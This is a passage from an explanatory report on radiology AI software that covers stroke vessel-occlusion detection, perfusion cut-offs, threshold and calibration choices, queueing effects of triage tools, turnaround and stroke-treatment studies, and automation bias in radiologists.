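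These chains of trained networks and fixed rules are still getting longer. Qure.ai's qCT Lung detects nodules 4 mm or larger and reports their texture, calcification, spiculation, volume and diameter, according to *FDA Clears Chest CT AI Software* (Hall, 2026). A companion product scores the calcium in the heart's arteries and sorts patients into four risk levels. A small difference in the score can move a patient near a boundary into a different level.

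### Blocked arteries in the brain

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can sometimes remove the clot with a catheter if they find it quickly. They look for it with CT angiography, a scan taken while dye makes the arteries bright. The internal carotid artery carries blood into the head and continues as the middle cerebral artery, whose trunk doctors call M1. M1 divides into M2 branches, which divide into the smaller M3 and M4 branches.

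*RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection* (Ha, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule with a network for detecting blockages in the brain's large vessels. RAPID CTA measures how much dye-filled vessel it finds on each side of the brain. In this study it flagged a scan if one side had less than 60% of the other's. JLK LVO first uses classical processing to flatten the scan into an image that keeps the brightest value along each line of sight. One network then outlines the vessels, another estimates the probability of a blockage, and a fixed threshold of 0.5 determines whether the scan is flagged.

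The researchers ran both products on scans of 176 consecutive patients with suspected stroke at a South Korean hospital. Of these patients, 53 had a blockage that the products should detect.

| | RAPID CTA | JLK LVO |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83% | 83% |
| Specificity | 89% | 96% |
| Sensitivity for M1 | 94% | 100% |
| Sensitivity for M2 | 40% | 30% |
| Missed blockages | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms | 13 | 5 |

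The two products missed six of the same blockages, all in M2 branches. If their errors had been independent, they would typically have shared one or two misses, and a clinic that acted on a flag from either product would have found about 97% of the 53 blockages. Because they shared six, it would have found 47, or 89%. In four of the six cases, the blocked stretch was short or the vessel small, and neighbouring arteries had refilled the vessel beyond the clot, so the scan still showed dye on both sides. Ha and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to rely on the same loss of brightness that the rule measures.

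RAPID CTA's comparison of the two sides can also fail when both are blocked, because each looks normal relative to the other. RAPID CTA found 75% of these blockages and JLK LVO found all of them, though there were only a few. The most common identified cause of RAPID CTA's false alarms was a narrowed artery that still let blood through.

All the scans in the study came from one scanner, and only ten or so patients had a blocked M2 branch. JLK staff were among the authors, and the experts who decided which arteries were blocked also used perfusion maps from another JLK product. The difference in specificity nearly disappeared (81% for RAPID CTA and 80% for JLK LVO) when the researchers loosened both cut-offs so that each product flagged more scans and detected 91% of the blockages.

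Other studies also find that sensitivity falls in the smaller branches. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Large Vessel Occlusion* pooled 11 studies with 10,937 patients and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, but results varied so much between studies that these averages are a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* (2026) cites an evaluation at several centres in which sensitivity was 69.2% for M2 and above 87.3% for M1. The effect of training is clearer in a network for catheter angiography, a different kind of imaging. According to *Validation of a deep-learning based thrombus classifier on digital subtraction angiography*, the network found 87.6% of blockages in M1 and M2, the kind it was trained on, but only 23.1% of those in M3 and M4.

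In April 2022 the FDA sent health care providers a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), because reports from clinical use suggested that some of them did not know what this software was for. The FDA warned that a scan the software does not flag may still show a blockage, that a product may not cover every artery in the brain, and that a flag does not replace a physician's reading. It asked providers to check which vessels their product covers.

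An FDA-funded study of two cleared products at two US medical centres supported the warning. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2023) reports that sensitivity in the large arteries was similar to the manufacturers' figures but lower in M2 and the smaller branches, and that the software could not interpret quite a few scans. The products often sent results to phones with little or no notice that they were for triage only, so a doctor could mistake them for a diagnosis before a radiologist had looked at the scan.

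### Perfusion maps and their cut-offs

Finding the clot does not tell doctors how much of the brain they can still save. CT perfusion estimates this by scanning the brain repeatedly for about a minute while dye passes through it. Each point in the brain gives a curve of brightness over time, which depends on the blood flow there and on how the dye arrived:

C(t) = CBF · ∫₀ᵗ A(s) R(t − s) ds

C is the curve in the tissue, A is the curve in an artery that feeds the brain, CBF is cerebral blood flow, and R is the share of dye still in the tissue a given time after it arrived. The software measures C and A and solves the equation for CBF and R. It also calculates Tmax, the delay before R peaks.

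RAPID, a widely used perfusion product, applies two fixed rules. It classifies tissue as core, which is probably beyond saving, if its blood flow is less than 30% of that on the opposite side. It classifies tissue as short of blood if its Tmax is above 6 seconds. The difference between the two volumes is the tissue that treatment might save. *RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke* (Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a core of 57 mL and a total undersupplied volume of 224 mL, which left about 167 mL that treatment might save.

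The results depend heavily on the cut-offs. In another of Buoso and colleagues' patients, the undersupplied area was 182 mL with a cut-off of 4 seconds, 125 mL with 6 seconds and 56 mL with 10 seconds. The core was 40 mL with the usual 30% cut-off and 0 mL with a 20% cut-off. Manufacturers also choose different cut-offs. *Understanding CT Perfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) reports that Olea, a rival product, may use 25% for the core and a different measure of delay.

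Buoso and colleagues report that infarct core volumes from different products can differ by 15 to 20 mL. Some trials of clot removal excluded patients with a core above 70 mL. A patient with a core of 60 mL on one product could have 75 to 80 mL on another and exceed that limit, without any change in the brain. More recent trials suggest that some patients with large cores also benefit from treatment, which is a further reason not to base the decision on the volume alone.

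No single cut-off suits every patient, because the scan measures blood flow at one moment, and whether tissue dies also depends on how long the shortage lasts. *Imaging-to-recanalization delay influences perfusion CT threshold calibration for follow-up infarct volume estimation* (2026) tested 11 cut-offs in patients whose arteries doctors had fully reopened. A cut-off of 24% agreed best with the final damage overall, but 20% to 22% agreed best when the artery was open within 100 minutes of the scan. The type of tissue also matters. A 43-patient study cited by *The Role of CT Perfusion in the Evaluation and Management* (2025) found that using one cut-off for the whole brain could overestimate the damage in white matter and underestimate it in grey matter.

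### Movement, timing and blind spots

Dye brightens brain tissue by only a few Hounsfield units, while bone measures hundreds. If the patient's head moves, a point in the image that showed brain can briefly show bone or fluid, and this change hides the much smaller one caused by the dye. Software realigns the images, but not always successfully. Buoso and colleagues describe a 79-year-old man, paralysed on the right side, who moved sharply during the scan. RAPID reported a core of 0 mL, although an ordinary CT scan already showed damaged tissue. Movement can also create patches of apparently poor blood flow, which a radiologist can recognise because they do not follow the territory of any artery.

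If the dye arrives late, perhaps because the patient has a weak heart, the scan may end before the dye has washed out, and the software has to calculate from an incomplete curve. RAPID can display a warning when this happens, but the warning does not correct the volumes, so somebody still has to inspect the curves.

The choice of where to measure the artery curve is just as delicate. *Robust Quantification of Affected Brain Volume from Computed Tomography Perfusion* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a network placed its measuring point one pixel off in one direction and two slices' worth of pixels off in another. The shift was barely visible on the image, but the curve was almost flat. Every value in the brain map depends on that curve. If the curve had the right shape but half the correct height, the calculated flow would double everywhere, and comparing the two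 sides of the brain would cancel the error. That comparison cannot correct a flat or jagged curve, because its shape is wrong.

Kim and colleagues, some of whom work for the software company Neurophet, built a combined system to catch such faults. One network locates five points in arteries and three in veins, and a coded search looks for a better curve within eight pixels of each. Small trained models then check whether the curves look normal and whether the system has confused an artery with a vein, and rules check the height, width and timing of the peak. The software solves the equation only after these checks, using standard linear algebra. If no usable pair of curves remains, it issues a warning.

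On 60 scans that an expert considered unsuitable or risky to use, the system issued a warning for 48 and RapidAI for 37. The comparison probably makes the new system look better than it is. The researchers collected 81 scans on which at least one of the two products had issued a warning, then left out the 21 that the expert considered suitable, so unnecessary warnings did not count against either product. The scans also lasted 45 seconds, while RapidAI's instructions call for 60 to 70. The researchers could compare volumes with MRI scans for only 16 patients, who had the MRI within three hours. The average error was 7.9 mL for their system and 11.3 mL for RapidAI, while the damaged area averaged only 10.7 mL.

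The software can miss strokes even on a perfect scan. Small strokes deep in the brain may not reach the cut-offs, and bone at the base of the skull disturbs images of the cerebellum. Buoso and colleagues show one patient with a stroke in the thalamus and another with a stroke in the cerebellum, and RAPID reported 0 mL for both. They chose their cases for teaching, so the cases do not indicate how often this happens. A report of 0 mL looks the same whether the brain is healthy, the patient moved or the stroke lies where the method works poorly.

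### Comparing the risks

| | Fixed rule | Trained network | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers an error | An image that breaks the designer's assumption, such as a blockage on both sides | An image unlike the training images, or one without the clue the network relies on | Either of these, or a change that one part tolerates and another does not |
| Whether it repeats | Yes, on the same image and usually on similar ones | Yes on the same image, but similar images may give different results | Yes on the same image, but a tiny shift early on can change the final result |
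| Whether a radiologist can see it | Often, if the software shows the outline, curve or measurement | A wrong mark is visible, but its cause usually is not | A wrong mark is visible, but a deleted finding is not |
| How it spreads | A wrong number enters every later formula | Later stages never receive a missed finding | Both, and a later rule can turn a small error into a different decision |
| How to test it | Test objects of known size, and cases on both sides of each cut-off | Many patients, broken down by scanner, disease type and patient group | Both kinds of test, on each stage and on the whole chain |

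Fixed rules are easier to test than trained networks because the right answer is often known in advance. Vital Images, for example, checked its volume measurements on artificial nodules in a model of the chest. No such model exists for everything a network might encounter, so a developer has to collect real cases, which may not include the difficult ones.

To a radiologist, though, a commercial rule that does not display its measurements can be as opaque as a network. An experienced neuroradiologist reviewed the 13 false alarms from RAPID CTA and found no plausible cause for five of them. An engineer could probably have traced those five in the code, but hospitals do not have it.

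Networks and rules can also fail on the same cases. The shared M2 misses suggest that replacing a rule with a network helps little when the image shows only a weak sign of the disease. For the same reason, using a rule to check a network adds less protection than their separate error rates would imply. The check is more useful if it relies on different information, such as a perfusion scan or the patient's symptoms, which may point to a blockage that the angiogram hardly shows.

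### Rules that warn and rules that delete

Fixed rules are most justified as safeguards before the analysis. They can reject a flat artery curve, a scan with missing slices or a scan in which the patient moved too much, any of which could otherwise lead to a wrong answer that looks normal on the screen. These rules depend on physics and anatomy, which do not change when a developer retrains a network. Rules also keep measurements in units that a radiologist can check. A radiologist who doubts a nodule diameter of 7 mm can measure it again, but cannot check a network's score of 0.62 in the same way.

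Rules applied after the network are harder to defend when they remove its findings. On sharp-kernel scans processed by AVIEW LCS, a radiologist would have seen fewer nodules than the software had found and would have had no reason to suspect that any were missing. Showing every candidate is unrealistic, though, because a radiologist who faces dozens of false marks on each scan may start to ignore them all.

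The objection also applies to networks that delete findings. VD30's filters for the colon and for bony protrusions are networks, and a radiologist cannot see what they removed or why. Siemens' engineers can at least inspect the rules that label nodules as calcified. Errors are hard to notice because the software deletes findings without a trace, whether it uses a network or a fixed rule.

Software could label doubtful findings rather than hide them, for example with a fainter mark and the word "calcified", or it could state how many it has hidden. This would take the radiologist a little more time and bring back some of the false marks. Developers can measure how many true findings a filter removes by running the product with and without it on the same scans and asking radiologists to review everything it removed. Siemens ran VD30 in both modes on the same 712 scans but published only that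 the results had met its criteria.

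## Turning a score into a flag or a place in the queue

After the networks and rules have run, most products compare a score with a threshold. In a CADt product, the threshold affects both which scans the software flags and how long patients wait, because moving one scan up the queue moves others down.

### Choosing the threshold

The figures below are invented. They describe one piece of software at three thresholds, used on 1,000 screened women of whom five have cancer.

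| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 90% | 75% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% | 97% |
| Women recalled | 204 | 104 | 34 |
| Youden index | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Cost if a missed cancer equals 50 false alarms | 212 | 125 | 92 |
| Cost if a missed cancer equals 500 false alarms | 324 | 350 | 655 |

A common method is to pick the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here that is the middle threshold. Blum and colleagues used this method for the Swiss mammograms. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. Among these women, though, a point of sensitivity is a twentieth of a cancer, while a point of specificity is about ten healthy women. Anyone who chooses by the Youden index is therefore treating one missed cancer as exactly as bad as 199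 false alarms, probably without knowing it. If one patient in ten had the disease, they would be treating a missed case as exactly as bad as nine false alarms.

A screening service can instead choose the threshold based on the number of women its clinics can examine. If it can recall at most 5%, it has to use the high threshold, and the software will miss a quarter of the cancers. A target recall rate is appealing because staff can check it straight away.

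Cost weights make the trade-off explicit. Somebody decides how many false alarms (w) one missed cancer is worth, and the developer picks the threshold with the lowest total:

cost = w × missed cancers + false alarms

The high threshold is best when w is 50, and the low one is best when w is 500. Doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about w, and their disagreement cannot be settled with test data.

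### What a flag means when disease is rare

Suppose software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 scans. If 10% of the scans are positive, the software flags 90 of the 100 diseased patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of all flags are true. If only 1% are positive, it flags 9 of 10 diseased patients and 99 of 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of the 108 flags, or 8.3%, are then true. In general, with prevalence π (the share of scans that show the disease),

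share of flags that are true = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)]

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity.

Manufacturers usually test their products on sets of images with a much higher rate of disease than a hospital sees. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook on US regulation, reports that Aidoc submitted results for its pneumothorax triage product showing a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 chest X-rays, 139 of them positive. About three quarters of the flags in that test were correct. In a hospital where 1% of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, only about 9% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity, and staff might well conclude that the product was faulty.

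### Calibration, and why the AUC can stay the same

A score is calibrated if it matches how often disease is present, so that 20% of scans scored 0.2 show the disease. Many scores are not calibrated, including the QI score for breast MRI. Calibration makes it easy to weigh missed cases against false alarms. If a missed case is as bad as w false alarms, the software should flag every scan whose probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + w), which is about 2% when w is 50.

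Software that is well calibrated at one hospital is often poorly calibrated at another. In the example above, software that printed "50%" beside each flag would be right in the first hospital but badly wrong in the second, where the true figure is 8.3%, even though its sensitivity and specificity would be the same in both.

The AUC does not reflect such problems, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose healthy women's scores follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 5% of them. A new mammography machine then raises every score by a little over a third of the curve's standard deviation, and the software now flags 10% of healthy women. The cancers' scores have risen by the same amount, so each cancer still outranks the same healthy women and the AUC is unchanged.

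### Google's system in the NHS

Kelly and colleagues saw this happen when they moved Google's mammography system from old images to current ones. They first ran it on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS breast screening services, nearly all from 2015 and 2016, and counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months. All the sensitivities look low because this follow-up includes cancers found at the next screening three years later. The system found 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader 43.7%. Specificity was 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the reader. In a simulation where the system replaced the second reader, total reading time fell by 32%, although the extra reads to settle disagreements or review recalls rose by 60%.

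The researchers then connected the system to 12 screening sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. It analysed 9,266 women's mammograms, but nobody acted on its output. The researchers used the 2016 images to set an initial threshold for each of the two services. These thresholds proved far too sensitive, so they raised them after about two weeks.

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
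|---|---|---|
| System, threshold from 2016 images | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUC was 0.98 both on the old images and in the silent study, so there is no sign that the system had become worse at ranking. However, the AUC covers only cancers found at screening, and the silent study had only 73 of them.

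The adjustment was meant to keep the system's recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. The system ended exactly two points above at service 1 but more than five points above at service 2. This was difficult partly because more than the images had changed since 2016. Some services had newer machines, on which the system recalls more women, but the human readers had also begun to recall women less often, especially at service 2, and the later weeks of the study happened to include more cancers.

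Weekly figures also fluctuated for both the readers and the system, largely because of chance. A service that screens 400 women a week and has a true recall rate of 10% will see weekly rates anywhere between about 7% and 13%. Cancers are much scarcer. Service 1 found 23 in the whole study, or two or three a week, so a fall in sensitivity could go unnoticed for months. The researchers therefore relied on the recall rate, which measures how often the software flags women but not whether it flags the right ones.

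They also found that the system was not perfectly calibrated, and suggest that a separate calibration step might make it easier to set thresholds at new sites. They expect a new threshold to compensate for moderate changes in the images, but large changes may require retraining.

### Triage as a queue

In the London study, the system's result was ready a median of 17.7 minutes after the mammogram, while the first human reader read the mammogram after 2.08 days. CADt products try to use that gap to get suspicious scans read sooner. Producing a result quickly is easy. Aidoc's pneumothorax product, for example, sends its notification in 13.1 seconds, according to RAPS. The benefit to the patient depends on how much sooner a doctor opens the scan, which depends on the queue.

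Researchers at the FDA have modelled this. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, treat the radiologist as a server and the scans as customers. Without software, the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. With it, flagged scans go first, and the radiologist breaks off an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one comes in. In the simplest version there is one radiologist, and every scan takes the same average time T to read. The load ρ is the share of the radiologist's time that the arriving scans fill, and ρ₊ is the part of it that comes from flagged scans. The average waits are

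without software: T · ρ / (1 − ρ)

flagged: T · ρ₊ / (1 − ρ₊)

not flagged: T / [(1 − ρ)(1 − ρ₊)] − T

The table uses their main example, in which the reading time is 10 minutes, 10% of scans show disease, and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88%. At these values, the software flags about 20% of all scans.

| Load | Wait without software | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
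|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (quiet) | 4 min | under 1 min | 5 min |
| 0.8 (busy) | 40 min | 2 min | 50 min |
| 0.95 (nearly overwhelmed) | 190 min | 2 min | 238 min |

In the quiet department, even perfect software could save at most four minutes. In the busy one, the average diseased patient waits about 36 minutes less. That average includes the 5% of diseased patients whom the software misses, who wait 50 minutes instead of 40. In the nearly overwhelmed department, a missed patient waits almost four hours, which is 48 minutes longer than without the software.

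Triage software adds no reading capacity, so the average wait over all patients is the same with and without it at every load. Flagged patients wait less because the others wait longer. Most of the others are healthy and lose only time, but some have an urgent condition that the software is not designed to detect.

Another way to set the operating point is to minimize the average wait of diseased patients. Lowering the threshold flags more of them, which shortens that wait, but it also moves more healthy patients up the queue with them, which lengthens it. If the software flagged every scan, scans would be read in order of arrival and the gain would be zero. In the busy example, the best threshold saves about 40 minutes, slightly more than the one in the table.

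### Several products in one queue

The FDA has cleared more than 87 triage products, and a hospital may run several at once. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended the model to this case in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. They simulated a busy radiologist reading brain scans with software that flags only blocked large vessels. Patients with a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed between the brain and the skull, waited longer as a result. At the threshold that saved stroke patients the most time, the extra delay averaged under 15 minutes. At a much lower threshold, it grew to about 50 minutes, and stroke patients saved less time. The simulation assumed 30 minutes per scan and far more disease than many departments see, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

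A hospital with two products must also decide whether to put every flagged scan into one fast lane or rank the diseases, so that a suspected blocked artery, for example, always goes ahead of a suspected bleed. Ranking generally saves more time for patients with the top-ranked disease but makes those with lower-ranked diseases wait longer. Since May 2026, the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has included the software, so manufacturers and hospitals can enter their own figures.

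Products that look for many things at once have the same problem within a single scan. In November 2026 the FDA cleared a2z-Omni-Triage, which flags nine findings on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. It and its two sister products now cover 26 findings, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). False alarms add up across findings, so 74% of healthy patients would be moved up the queue if the 26 findings were unrelated and each had a specificity of 95%.

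### Lung clots in Chicago

The model's main prediction is that triage helps busy departments. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), from the FDA and the University of Chicago, checked this against hospital records in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for 11,252 chest CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, from before and after the hospital installed Aidoc's triage product.

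In working hours, the average for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a saving of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). At nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, which could be due to chance. New scans of all kinds reached the radiologists every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them, so the queue was shorter at the times when the software had no clear effect. The model had predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them.

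The agreement is encouraging but not as strong as it looks. Waiting times in a queue are very sensitive to the number of radiologists on duty, which the researchers could not tell from the timestamps, so they relied on what the department told them. They discarded 5,327 of the 16,579 scans, almost a third, because staff had entered a scan time later than the report time. The study also compared two periods between 2018 and 2022, and other things in the hospital may have changed in that time.

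Thompson and colleagues list earlier studies of the same kind of software, and the results disagree. Batra and colleagues found a saving of 12 minutes, while Schmuelling and colleagues found a non-significant saving of 7 minutes. Topff and colleagues found the largest effect, for clots discovered by chance on scans ordered for another reason. The median time to a report for these clots fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148 minutes. Savage and colleagues also studied such clots and found no significant change. A five-day queue leaves much more time to save than a one-hour queue, so differences of this size between hospitals are roughly what one would expect from the model.

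### Brain haemorrhage

Prospective studies of brain haemorrhage triage are just as divided. Arbabshirani and colleagues ran a network for three months on head CTs as they arrived. It moved 60 scans from the routine list to the urgent one, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 512 to 19 minutes, according to *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*. The network was not especially accurate, with an AUC of 0.846, but the time fell so much because the routine list was so slow. A haemorrhage that the network missed would have stayed on that list, probably for most of a working day.

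Savage and colleagues tested Aidoc's product prospectively on 9,954 head CTs at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that the average turnaround for scans with a haemorrhage was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it, a difference that could be chance. The radiologists' specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3% with the software. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, Savage and colleagues concluded that the tool improved neither diagnosis nor reporting times.

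A quiet department is an unlikely explanation, because a wait of almost two and a half hours seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. One plausible explanation is that turnaround includes dictating and signing the report, which a flag does not speed up. Another is that staff may have already marked the most worrying scans as urgent, so the software mostly flagged patients who were at the front of the queue. The second explanation fits *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, in which flagged head CTs were opened much sooner for outpatients but no sooner for emergency patients.

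How the flag reaches the radiologist also matters. At the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, pop-up notifications had no effect on waiting times, but reordering the reading list cut them, according to Health Imaging's *AI tells radiologists which CTs to read next*. With a reordered list, a busy radiologist doesn't have to stop and look for the flagged scan, because it comes up next.

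Faster reports do not necessarily change treatment. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* (Bark and colleagues, 2024) found a minimal improvement in diagnostic time and no significant difference in how soon patients moved to a higher level of care or had emergency surgery.

Some recent studies don't measure the patient's wait. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) reports that software interpreted emergency brain scans about 59 minutes sooner than radiologists did. A hospital could save at most that much time, and only if somebody acted on every result at once. The software was also less accurate on night shifts, when a hospital might rely on it most.

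A prospective study from Singapore, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), reports a much bigger effect on 1,054 chest X-rays. Average turnaround fell from 876 to 82 minutes when eight radiologists used a reordered list and software that drafted reports. But turnaround for normal X-rays fell almost as steeply, from 826 to 88 minutes. Reordering cannot speed up the whole queue, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the drafting software, which cut the median time spent on a report from 2 minutes to about half a minute. The study also measured turnaround from the start of the radiologist's reading session, not from when the patient had the X-ray, and the radiologists had read the same images a few weeks earlier.

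### Stroke alerts

The best evidence for triage comes from a randomised trial in stroke. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied four hospitals in the Houston area that installed Viz.AI's software for detecting blocked large vessels. The software sent an alert to the phones of the whole stroke team, who could view the scan and message one another in the same app. Randomising individual patients was impractical, so the hospitals switched the alerts on one after another, about six weeks apart, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. This design helps separate the software's effect from the gradual improvement that stroke teams work towards anyway.

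The trial included 243 patients who had a clot removed by catheter, 140 before the switch and 103 after it. The median time from arrival at the hospital to the start of the procedure fell from 100 to 88 minutes. After adjustment for age, sex and the severity of the stroke, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Nearly all of it came between the scan and the procedure, when the team has to assemble.

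The share of patients who were functionally independent at 90 days did not differ significantly, at 32% before and 42% after. An analysis of earlier trials, cited by the FDA's queue researchers, suggests that treating patients 15 minutes sooner leaves 3.9% of them less disabled. At that rate, saving 11 minutes would help about 3 patients in 100, and a trial of 243 patients is too small to detect that difference. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but saving 11 minutes could hardly account for that. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, though they note that fewer of the later patients had a blocked internal carotid artery, which is especially dangerous.

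The trial tested the detection software and the shared app as a package, so it cannot separate their effects. The phone alerts in Houston probably worked because they went to everyone who had to prepare the treatment, whereas pop-ups in Texas did not speed up haemorrhage reading. Staff in Houston also knew that colleagues could see how quickly they responded. Because the trial enrolled only patients who had the procedure, it provides no data on false alarms or on patients who missed out on treatment because nobody spotted the blockage.

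Newer reports also found faster treatment, but their study designs are weaker. Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, compared 84 patients treated before one hospital installed the Viz.AI software with 138 treated afterwards, and found that the later group was treated faster. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software, and the comparison covers four years, long enough for a stroke team to become faster without it. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, cites a comparison in which the team heard about the blockage 22 minutes sooner than with standard care and treatment began 23 minutes sooner, about twice the saving in the Houston trial.

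## How radiologists respond to the output

Marks, scores and flags affect patients through the people who act on them. A radiologist can stop an error by overruling a wrong output, but can also respond wrongly in three ways. They may accept a false mark and recall a healthy person, dismiss a true mark and send home someone with cancer, or assume an unmarked area is clear and miss a lesion they would have found unaided.

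Researchers call it a commission error when a radiologist accepts a false mark, and an omission error when a radiologist misses a lesion because the software did not mark it. Both are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when it is wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes the opposite tendency, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. It also notes that recent studies cast doubt on whether humans and software catch each other's errors as well as people had hoped.

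### All three errors in one experiment

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment on 120 film mammograms that the Florence screening programme had reported as normal. Two years later, 89 of the women were still healthy and 31 had developed cancer. Nineteen radiologists read all the films unaided, then again one or two weeks later with printouts of the software's marks. With the printouts, sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of healthy women recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%.

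The software put false marks on the images of 73 of the 89 healthy women. In 1,387 readings of those 73 women's images, the marks led to 118 extra recalls, or about one in every twelve readings.

Radiologists also dismissed many correct marks. Eleven of the cancers were clearly visible on the original films, and the software marked ten of them. Even with the marks, the radiologists recalled these women in only 62.6% of readings, so they dismissed a correct mark on a visible cancer at least three times in ten.

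The software left 16 cancers unmarked. In 304 readings of these cancers, radiologists suspected cancer 77 times when they read unaided but only 31 times with the printouts. The reported sensitivity does not reflect this drop, because Ciatto and colleagues counted every woman recalled in the unaided reading as recalled with CAD too. They did so because the product's intended use allowed a mark to add a recall but never to cancel one. If they had subtracted the lost suspicions, the gain would have been at most 12 detections instead of 58, and sensitivity would have risen only to about 34%. Some of the drop may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings, although inconsistency should create new suspicions about as often as it removes old ones.

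### Before, during or after the read

The order of reading should affect how often each error occurs.

| | False mark accepted | True mark dismissed | Unmarked lesion missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks appear after an unaided read | The reader has an opinion to weigh against the mark | Likely if the reader has already rejected that spot | Rare if the reader keeps every earlier suspicion |
| Marks are on the screen from the start | The mark draws attention before the reader has searched | Likely if most marks are false | The reader may search unmarked areas less |
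| A verdict appears before the read | The reader may look for reasons to agree | Less likely, since the reader expects to find something | A verdict of "normal" may encourage a quick read |

Pesapane and colleagues tested how often radiologists follow wrong recommendations from software, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists rated 200 mammograms on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, on which 1 means nothing abnormal, 4 a suspicious finding that needs a biopsy and 5 a probable cancer. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the software's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they decided first and saw it afterwards, they changed their answer towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

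An unaided first read therefore gave little protection, probably because the readers were free to change their minds. It protects patients better under the rule that Ciatto and colleagues applied, in which the software cannot cancel a recall. However, the reader's own false alarms also remain under this rule.

Software that sorts the queue can influence the reading even if it marks nothing on the images. Somebody then reads a list with an unusually high share of cancers, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this may shift the reader's decision threshold without their noticing.

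### Category, score or outline

The largest effects come from experiments in which the software suggests a finished answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that actually came from the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

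| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read these cases without a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but cautions that it measures the response to supposed advice, not to a product in use. A category is also especially easy to copy because it is already in the form the radiologist must enter in the report.

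An outline or a box leaves more of the judgement to the reader. In a 2025 experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall. Where the software had placed a false mark, inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers rated it as clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. The study had only three readers at each level, but people who have seen many harmless bends and forks in arteries can probably recognise another one.

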